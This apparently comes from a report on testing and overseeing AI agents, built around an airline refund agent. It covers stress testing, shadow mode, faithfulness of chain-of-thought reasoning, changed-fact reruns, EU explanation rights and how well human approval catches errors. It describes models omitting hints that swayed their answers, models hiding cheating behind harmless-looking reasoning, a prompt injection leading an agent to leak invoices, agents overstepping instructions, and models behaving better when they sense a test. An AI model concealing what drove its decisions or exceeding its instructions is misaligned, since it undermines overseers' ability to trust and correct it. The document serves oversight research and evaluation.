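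Engineers call this accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds: giving the agent far more tasks than it would normally get, feeding it corrupted or hostile inputs, and creating faults in its surroundings, such as broken tools. The hostile conditions include web pages with planted instructions and tools the agent isn't authorised to use. The tests should also show whether the company's controls detect a failure, contain it and allow recovery.

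A clean result can be much stronger evidence of safety when skilled attackers do the testing. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, that is roughly as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. These numbers are hypothetical, and a company would have to estimate its own, for example by giving testers agents with known faults and measuring how often they find them. A campaign of 100 probes, each based on the last, still counts as one trial. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better because of it.

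Accelerated tests don't directly give the failure rate in normal use. If 300 runs with forced timeouts produced no double payments, the airline could say that timeouts cause double payments in fewer than 1% of cases. Multiplying by the frequency of timeouts would give a rate below 1 in 100,000 refunds, but that rate would cover only double payments caused by timeouts, and would hold only if forced timeouts resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical even of this kind of extrapolation. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load, but software has no comparable measure of stress, so they considered stress testing more useful for finding faults than for estimating reliability. Stress testing also can't rule out failures under conditions that nobody thought to create.

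### Running the agent without letting it act

In shadow mode, an agent processes real cases but the company blocks its actions. For example, staff go on deciding refunds while the company records what the agent would have done. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends shadow mode for finding privacy leaks and measuring how often the agent meets unfamiliar inputs. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, adds that it exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. A test on past claims could miss those corrections, because old records may contain only the corrected version.

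The usual measure in shadow mode is how often the agent agrees with staff. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) compares the agent's decisions with those of people who haven't seen them, and classes every disagreement as a task that needs a person. This can penalise an agent for being more accurate than the staff. If the agent gets 1% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and staff independently get 3% wrong, they will disagree on about 4% of cases, and staff will be wrong in three-quarters of those. A company that required 98% agreement would reject this agent. Somebody therefore has to establish the right answer in each disagreement, and in a random sample of agreements in case the agent and staff are both wrong.

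Shadow mode can't show what follows from the agent's actions. When the company blocks a refund, the agent never gets a real reply from the payment system, so it doesn't have to handle a timeout or a customer who complains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that safety-critical networks move from shadow mode to a limited release on a small share of real traffic, but only after engineers have bounded the risk. Even then, how often people step in is a poor measure of failure. Pan and colleagues note that records of drivers taking over from autonomous cars omit dangerous behaviour that didn't lead to a takeover.

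### Capping losses to reduce the evidence needed

The airline can also reduce the amount of testing needed by limiting the cost of each error. Ticket refunds needed 2,100 clean cases because each error could cost $2,000. If the airline caps the agent's refunds at $200, the break-even error rate rises from 0.14% to 1.4%, and about 210 clean cases are enough. The agent could take over small refunds after a week of testing, while staff continue to handle the large ones.

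Kaur derives a similar result from how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay unnecessarily. In Kaur's example, the tester starts with even odds and wants to distinguish a 1% failure rate from half that. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the tester needs 915 cases without a failure. If it is only ten times as bad, 458 are enough. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that takes about 46,000 cases, even at the ten-to-one ratio.

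A cap doesn't make the agent more reliable, and it may not limit the loss as intended. An agent that can pay only $200 at a time might pay $2,000 in ten instalments unless the payment system also limits the total per booking. Engineers can test whether the system allows this, which is far easier than estimating how often the agent would do it. A cap on payments also doesn't prevent wrongful refusals, such as the agent rejecting a valid $2,000 claim. To prevent that, the airline has to send every claim above $200 to staff before the agent decides it.

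## Checking whether the agent's decisions can be explained

An airline that has tested its refund agent knows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but that doesn't help an employee tell a customer why the agent refused her claim. The employee could give her a log of what the agent did, the reason the agent stated, the facts that actually changed its decision, or an account she could use to dispute the refusal. People call each of these an explanation, but having one doesn't mean having the others.

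### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the airline refunds wrongly charged baggage fees if customers claim within 30 days of the flight. A customer asks for $60 back on day 33. Her account still has a note about an unrelated claim the airline refused two years ago, which shouldn't matter under the airline's policy. The agent refuses the refund and writes that she claimed too late.

The log shows that the agent opened her booking, the policy and the note before closing the claim, but not which of them led it to close the claim. A log can rule out a stated reason, because an agent that never saw the flight date can't have refused over lateness. If the agent did read the date, the log still can't prove that lateness was the reason, since the agent may have ignored it.

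The stated reason is correct about both the dates and the policy. But when an employee reruns the claim without the note, the agent pays, although the claim is just as late. The note changed the decision and the agent never mentioned it. Even this discovery doesn't settle whether the refusal was right, which depends on the policy. (It was right.)

The customer needs to know which rule the airline applied, which facts about her it used, and how she can dispute them. The full log would contain too much detail for her to find this easily. A letter giving the 30-day limit as the reason would be easy to understand, but it would mislead her if the agent would also have refused her on day 20.

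This refusal would pass an accuracy test, because the customer got the decision the policy required. Pan and colleagues would probably still count it as a failure, because they hold that a right answer doesn't excuse invalid reasoning. The reasoning matters more across many claims, since the same agent may refuse on-time claims from customers who have a note and pay late claims from customers who don't.

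### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't a sign of a complete one. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

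Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 downloadable, open-weight models, several of them from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where one of the five written hints changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted the rate.

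Outside the laboratory, a hint might be a leaked answer, an instruction planted by an attacker or a belief the user has stated, according to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026). The last column below lists possible equivalents of Young's hints in a refund claim.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged | Possible equivalent for a refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | A note that the airline refused an earlier claim |
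| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | A supervisor's opinion in the file |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | A field that already marks the claim "ineligible" |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | A target for the number of refusals |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | Confidential data the agent shouldn't have |

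The note on the customer's account most resembles the hint that the models acknowledged least. However, the 35.5% acknowledgement rate for that hint may be too low. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers could have changed by chance, and a model can't acknowledge an influence that didn't exist. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If chance changed as many answers in the earlier-conversation test, it would account for more than a quarter of that test's 650 cases, and the real acknowledgement rate could be about 50%.

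The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its score in the original, but Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a different standard for acknowledgement and possibly an updated model. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 82.6%. The newer figures show that omissions remain common in models that companies can use, but they don't prove that models have become more candid.

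Acknowledgements are much rarer in the text that users see. Using a keyword search, Young found them in roughly 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning but none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models almost never mention a hint in the answer but not in the reasoning. Young calls the omission from answers "suppression", which may be too strong a word because the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Whatever the cause, an airline that relies on the agent's message to the customer is more likely to miss an influence than one that reads the agent's reasoning.

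Some companies can see only a summary of their agent's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return a model's full reasoning, but OpenAI releases only summaries for its o-series and GPT-5.5 reasoning models. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary can drop hesitations and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A summary also makes an outside test like Young's harder to interpret, because if something is missing, either the model or the summary could have left it out.

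### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth reading

A model may leave out some influences and still reveal its mistakes, especially on hard problems that it has to write out its working to solve. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites research finding that models struggle to evade monitoring on such problems, and evaluations that found most current frontier models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Its own experiments with school mathematics fit this view. Models with swapped reasoning traces still answered accurately until the problems became large, which suggests they needed the written working only for the harder ones.

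*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compared a probe, a small classifier that detects patterns in a model's internal activity, with monitors that read the model's reasoning. The monitors could match the probe when reliance on a hint produced a visible mismatch between the working and the answer, as it did in mathematics. An airline employee could look for the same mismatch. If the agent calculates a partial refund for a three-flight ticket, the employee can redo the sum and see whether the working leads to the amount paid. The employee can't do this when the agent refuses a refund by calling the customer's evidence "insufficient", because the refusal includes no working.

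But somebody has to notice the mistake. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts on one model's analyses matched those of human reviewers 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, it rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It unanimously accepted one that attributed a memory error to null characters hidden in a piece of text, which was impossible because every function involved stops at the same null character.

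Two people with the same information agreed moderately well, and much better than Li and colleagues' jury of models agreed with either of them. The strongest juror was GPT-5.4, so a newer model might do better. An airline that wants one model to check another's reasons can test the checker by planting false reasons and counting how many it catches. Stricter instructions may not help, since the jury labelled almost nothing as correct when it was given them.

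Companies can also make the reasoning less useful by trying to improve it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for bad reasoning during training still cheated, but their reasoning looked harmless. An airline that trains its own agent should therefore avoid rewarding it for reasons that read well.

### Is accuracy enough?

The argument for limiting an agent's authority to decisions that can be explained is that people can't contest, correct or learn from a decision they can't reconstruct. A customer who doesn't know why the agent refused her claim doesn't know what evidence to send, and staff can't repair a fault they can't identify. On this view, an agent shouldn't make such decisions alone until people can reconstruct them, however well it scores in tests.

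London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues against this kind of requirement. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. London argues that people should ask for the same kind of evidence about an opaque AI system, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it leads hospitals to choose less accurate systems.

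That choice can lead to many more errors. Suppose one refund agent is easy to explain and gets 3% of decisions wrong, while another is opaque and gets 1% wrong. With 300 claims a day, the first makes nine errors and the second makes three. To match the second agent, the airline would have to use the explanations to find and reverse six of the first agent's nine errors.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to the model. Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly, and argues that these are often as accurate as black box models when the data are well organised. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as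 COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts.

A language model can read a rambling complaint better than any short list of rules can, so the airline could have the agent extract the flight date, fare type and fee from the complaint and the booking. An ordinary program would then apply the 30-day rule. Staff could explain exactly how the program reached its decision and check the extracted facts against the booking. The note couldn't affect the outcome, because the program would never receive it. This wouldn't work for claims that need judgment, such as whether a doctor's letter justifies an exception.

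London's argument is strongest where the company can check outcomes directly. An overpayment shows up in the accounts, and a programmer can run tests on an agent's code. But the airline may never hear about a wrongful refusal unless the customer objects, and she is less likely to object if she doesn't know the reason for it. The airline can still measure wrongful refusals by having staff decide a sample of claims independently, but staff may not agree on the right answer for discretionary claims. The problem is worse in hiring, where a company that rejects 90 of 100 applicants sees how the other ten perform but learns almost nothing about whether the 90 rejections were mistakes.

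An accuracy score also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. If 2% of customers have a note, an agent that wrongly refuses all of them and makes no other mistakes is 98% accurate. If the airline merges with a rival and the share rises to 20%, the agent's accuracy falls to 80%. Somebody who knew that the agent refused customers with a note could have predicted this drop, but nobody could have predicted it from the accuracy score alone.

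For the airline, then, good test results may be enough to let the agent pay small claims, since nobody needs to contest a correct payment and many incorrect payments will show up in the accounts. The airline should let the agent refuse claims only if it can reconstruct those decisions, and otherwise have a person make them.

### Reconstructing decisions from the trace

To check whether it can reconstruct the agent's decisions, the airline needs someone who neither built nor runs the agent. That person takes a random sample of past decisions and works only from the traces, with the outcome and the message to the customer removed. For each case, they work out what information the agent had, which version of the policy applied, what the agent did, and what the policy required. They then compare their account with the payment system's records.

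Removing the outcome matters because a person who already knows that the agent refused a claim will easily find a reason for the refusal. The exercise often fails for mundane reasons, such as a policy page that has changed since the decision, or a trace that shows the agent searched the booking system but not what the search returned. Pan and colleagues accept that a company may need to protect sensitive content in its logs, as long as enough remains to reconstruct the event.

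As with testing for errors, if the reviewer can reconstruct all of 59 randomly chosen refusals, the airline can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of refusals are impossible to reconstruct. It should sample refusals separately, because a sample of all claims may contain few of them. A second reviewer should repeat some of the cases, since even Li and colleagues' human experts agreed only moderately. The airline should also record how long each case takes, because staff won't spend three hours reconstructing a $60 refusal when a customer complains.

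### Changing one fact and running the case again

A successful reconstruction shows what the agent did and what it should have done. To find out which facts affected the agent's decision, the airline has to change them and rerun the case in a test copy of its systems. It should change one fact that ought to affect the decision and one that ought not to. For the customer who claimed on day 33, those are the date of the claim and the note on her account.

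| Version of the claim | An agent that follows the 30-day rule | The agent in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 33, with the note | Refuses | Refuses |
| Day 20, with the note | Pays | Refuses |
| Day 33, without the note | Refuses | Pays |
| Day 20, without the note | Pays | Pays |

Both agents correctly refuse the original claim and would give lateness as the reason. By examining that one refusal, the airline has found two faults in the example agent, which refuses a claim made on time (second row) and pays a late one (third row).

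The last row is there because a decision can have two sufficient causes. Another agent might refuse any claim that is late or comes from a customer with a note. If a claim meets both conditions, changing either fact alone would leave the refusal in place, so a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing both would reverse the refusal and reveal the mistake. The number of pairs to test grows quickly, with ten facts making 45 pairs, so testers should start with the stated reason and the irrelevant facts that would do most harm if they influenced the decision, such as the customer's nationality or whether she has complained before.

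Each version also needs several runs, because agents can decide identical cases differently. If the agent refuses a particular claim 80% of the time with or without the note, one run of each version would still give different decisions 32% of the time. Ten runs of each are much more informative. If the agent refuses nine times with the note and twice without it, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

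The tester must change a fact everywhere it appears. If the complaint gives one flight date and the booking another, the agent may refuse because the dates conflict, and the tester would learn nothing about the deadline.

The airline can then compare stated reasons with observed effects across many cases. Suppose it takes 50 claims that the agent refused, citing lateness, and changes each one so that it meets the deadline. The agent should now pay nearly all of them, apart from those with another valid ground for refusal. If it still refuses 20, staff shouldn't repeat its stated reasons to customers. Even a good result covers only the facts that somebody thought to change, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating this kind of check as a certificate.

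When an irrelevant fact changes the agent's decisions, the simplest fix is usually to hide that fact from the agent. If the agent doesn't need account notes for other tasks, the airline could remove them from the data the agent can read. Telling the agent to ignore the notes is less dependable, and the airline would have to test whether it obeys.

### Legal rights to an explanation

In Europe, some people have a right to an explanation even if the company thinks its agent is accurate enough. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good.

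In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form the person can understand and use to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so an airline couldn't meet this standard by sending the customer its agent's trace.

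The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a changed-fact test measures. The Court also held that the agency had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the version it had given the customer. The case concerned a credit score, but a company that passes on a language model's stated reasons without testing them should worry about the same reasoning, because those may not be the principles the model actually applied.

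According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, a company that cites trade secrets as a reason not to explain an automated decision must still show the disputed information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then decides how much of it the person affected may see.

The GDPR right covers only decisions within that law's rules on automated decision-making, so it probably doesn't extend to a $60 baggage fee. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply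 when a person makes the final decision. Refund agents will rarely be high-risk, so the AI Act right matters mainly in areas such as hiring.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that people can't detect errors or discrimination without explanations of AI decisions. It calls for companies to provide these explanations without waiting for a request. It also notes that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already provides the right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

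Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but the right it grants will probably have little practical force until December 2, 2027, when the rules that classify the systems it covers as high-risk start to apply. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III but left the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, unchanged. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed sections include the classification rules. Even after December 2027, the exemption for systems already on the market may leave some people without the right. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects today would do better to rely on the GDPR, provided that no person played a real part in the decision.

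## Testing whether human approval catches errors

In arguing for staff approval of ticket refunds, the airline assumes that staff will catch 70% of the agent's mistakes. The approval record doesn't show whether an employee read the claim or clicked the button while talking to a colleague. Approval can look like a complete safeguard even when nobody has read the claim, because each refund still waits for someone to agree to it and the record names that person.

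To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs enough time, the facts that show the decision is wrong, the competence to recognise them, and the freedom to refuse. Companies can take away that freedom without meaning to. If a reviewer has to write an explanation when she rejects a refund but not when she approves one, approving is quicker. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had apparently extracted from company reports. People who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference, so a company would probably do better to make refusing as easy as approving.

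### Approving actions, approving plans and watching

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, or watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for two of these: "in the loop" for approving each decision and "on the loop" for monitoring.

Approving each action works best when the action can be judged by itself, like a refund with the claim attached, and badly when the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is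 correct and the filename is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

A plan makes the agent's purpose easier to judge. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the difference is probably due to users rejecting safe plans because they prefer another design. Approving a plan also doesn't cover what the agent does when the plan fails. A plan for PocketOS's agent would have described its routine task, not the deletion. The company therefore needs technical limits that make the agent ask again before it departs from the plan.

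Watching takes the least effort per action and suits work where harm builds up slowly or is easy to undo, such as a coding agent editing a copy of the code. It is a poor fit for refunds because the money may be gone before anyone can react.

### Where the 93% and 97% approval rates come from

Arguments that human approval doesn't work often cite two Anthropic figures for the share of Claude Code's permission prompts that users accept. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post, gives 93%, and the August 2026 announcement that also reported the rejected plans gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the increase doesn't show that users became less careful. The figures also leave out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking.

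You can't tell from an approval rate alone whether reviewers catch errors, because the rate depends on how often the agent proposes something bad as well as on how often the reviewer notices. The 93% approval rate is therefore not enough to support the conclusion Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, draws from it, that human approval is "a formality". If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a reviewer who approves only 93% is rejecting at least six valid refunds in every hundred. A reviewer who rejected 3% of refunds at random would approve 97% but catch only 3% of the errors.

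An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low catch rate, because it was announcing that an automated classifier would replace most of these prompts. But even if real developers caught three times as many of the commands, they would still miss 59% of them.

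The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had caught six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%, so they would have added very little as a second check.

Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety pipeline flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. If the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, that would also distort the comparison.

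Reviewers of agents' code also seem to become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while their inline comments fell by 22%. The typical submission stayed the same size, so easier work doesn't seem to explain the change. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. But these figures don't show whether the reviewers missed more bugs, and some reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

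### How often reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Experiments can measure it because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

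| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Valid requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

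More information clearly helped. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, although stating the consequence saved time. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they would probably do worse in a real queue, where unsafe requests are rare.

The table also shows why reviewers need time. Checking the airline's 300 daily baggage refunds at 39 seconds each would take more than three hours. If a manager allowed one hour, each refund would get 12 seconds, less than people spent on the short description.

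Reviewers often don't know that they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't detect. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but what they did was often too general to reveal the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

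Doctors make similar mistakes, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second scored 73.3%. That gap overstates how much the errors misled the second group, because those physicians also lost the benefit of correct advice on the three cases.

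Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they became more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, up from 34%) but less likely to resist wrong advice (35%, down from 92%). An airline that shows reviewers the policy page its agent relied on should therefore check that the reviewers still notice when the agent has misread the page.

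Some results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists with AI assistance went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6% of 5,264 readings, and from wrong to right in 9.1%. However, the 0.6% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right, so it is weak evidence of how often the pathologists caught the AI's errors.

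### When review makes decisions worse

A careful reviewer can still do harm by overruling an agent that is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

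Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone reached 55%, and people advised by the AI reached 69%, so involving people made the results worse than the AI's alone. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This may be because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

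These experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with newer studies and found a larger shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did most of the searching for studies and extracting of results, with only small human checks, so some entries may be wrong. Still, both analyses found a shortfall, although they share almost no studies. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found that people and AI together outperformed either alone in three of seven medical datasets. In the other four, people didn't correct enough of the AI's errors.

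The airline could easily end up in the same position. Suppose its agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of those errors but also reject 1% of the correct decisions. The reviewers then miss errors in 0.3% of all decisions and introduce errors in 0.99%, so the total error rate rises from 1% to about 1.3%. Review may still be worthwhile, because a wrongful $2,000 refund can cost much more than a refusal the customer can appeal, but the airline has to measure both kinds of mistake.

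The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is a reason to give staff only the claims that need judgment.

### Planting known errors in the queue

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own evidence that it works. The airline can get that evidence by adding claims with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the staff stop. If they stop 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%.

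That is precise enough to justify reviewing ticket refunds. Even at a catch rate of 56%, review saves more than it costs if the agent gets more than about 0.18% of refunds wrong, and the airline's agent gets 1% wrong. Judging individual employees would require a more precise estimate, since someone who stops 7 errors out of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. The airline can take them from its earlier tests instead of asking staff to invent them, since staff may choose obvious errors. It should report the catch rate separately for each kind of error, because an average depends heavily on which errors the tester picks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. Someone should also recheck the real claims that reviewers reject, to count wrongful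 refusals.

Planting all 50 errors in one day would make the measured catch rate misleadingly high. The airline handles 40 ticket refunds a day, so more than half the queue would be wrong and the staff would soon become suspicious. Planting one error a day would take 50 days and raise the share of wrong refunds from 1% to about 3.4%. The measured rate might still be a little too high, but it would be much closer to the rate in normal work.

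Rare errors are harder to catch because reviewers stop expecting them. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes experiments by Norman Mackworth from 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within half an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues may have found a similar effect. Their participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly vigilance fades.

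Workload can lower the catch rate in the same way, as it seems to have done in Anthropic's longer sessions. So the airline should run the test during ordinary shifts, including busy ones, and plant some errors near the end. Testing volunteers on a quiet morning would show staff at their best, which is less useful for deciding how much to rely on them.

Planted errors mustn't take effect when a reviewer approves them. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving a dangerous command never ran it. If the airline altered real claims this way, it would have to make sure the customer was still paid when a reviewer correctly rejected the altered version. It would be simpler to invent customers, give each of their claims a marker that the reviewer can't see, and have the payment system refuse any claim with that marker, even if the reviewer approves it.

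Before the test starts, an engineer should approve several planted claims and confirm that no money moves and no message goes out. After the test, somebody has to remove the planted claims from the accounts and the refund statistics.

Staff should know that the airline runs such tests, but not when, and they should see the results. Without the results, a reviewer may never learn which of her approvals were wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done, although practice may explain some of the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that results were better where participants got feedback. If the planted errors keep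 reviewers alert, the catch rate may fall when the airline stops planting them.

### The dispute over fewer approvals

Asking for approval too often can leave a company with no review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

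Fewer approvals would leave staff more time for each one. If they didn't have to check 300 baggage refunds, they could spend the three hours that would take on the 40 ticket refunds, which is nearly five minutes each. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched what they had asked for and whether they could undo it. Both are good criteria for deciding which actions need approval, and technical limits or automated checks can cover the others.

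Automated checks make mistakes too. Anthropic reports in an engineering post that its classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic warns against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The main objection to requiring fewer approvals is that people would have no chance to catch failures nobody expected. A company can require approval only for actions it already thinks are dangerous, and PocketOS didn't know how much its token allowed. Someone reviewing every action might notice an odd one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that supervising automation weakens the skills needed to supervise it, so people are least prepared for the rare failures where their supervision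 matters most.

This is a good reason to keep people involved but a weak one for making them approve everything, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts caught only about one dangerous command in twenty. Each day, the airline could instead have staff check 15 randomly chosen baggage refunds that the agent has already paid. If a new fault caused errors in one refund in ten and staff recognised 70% of the errors they saw, they would have an 89% chance of finding the fault within two days. To stay in practice, they could also decide a few claims each week without seeing the agent's answer.

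Checking afterwards can't prevent the first losses, which is tolerable when each one is $60 but wouldn't have been at PocketOS.

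## Assessing whether the organisation can govern the agent

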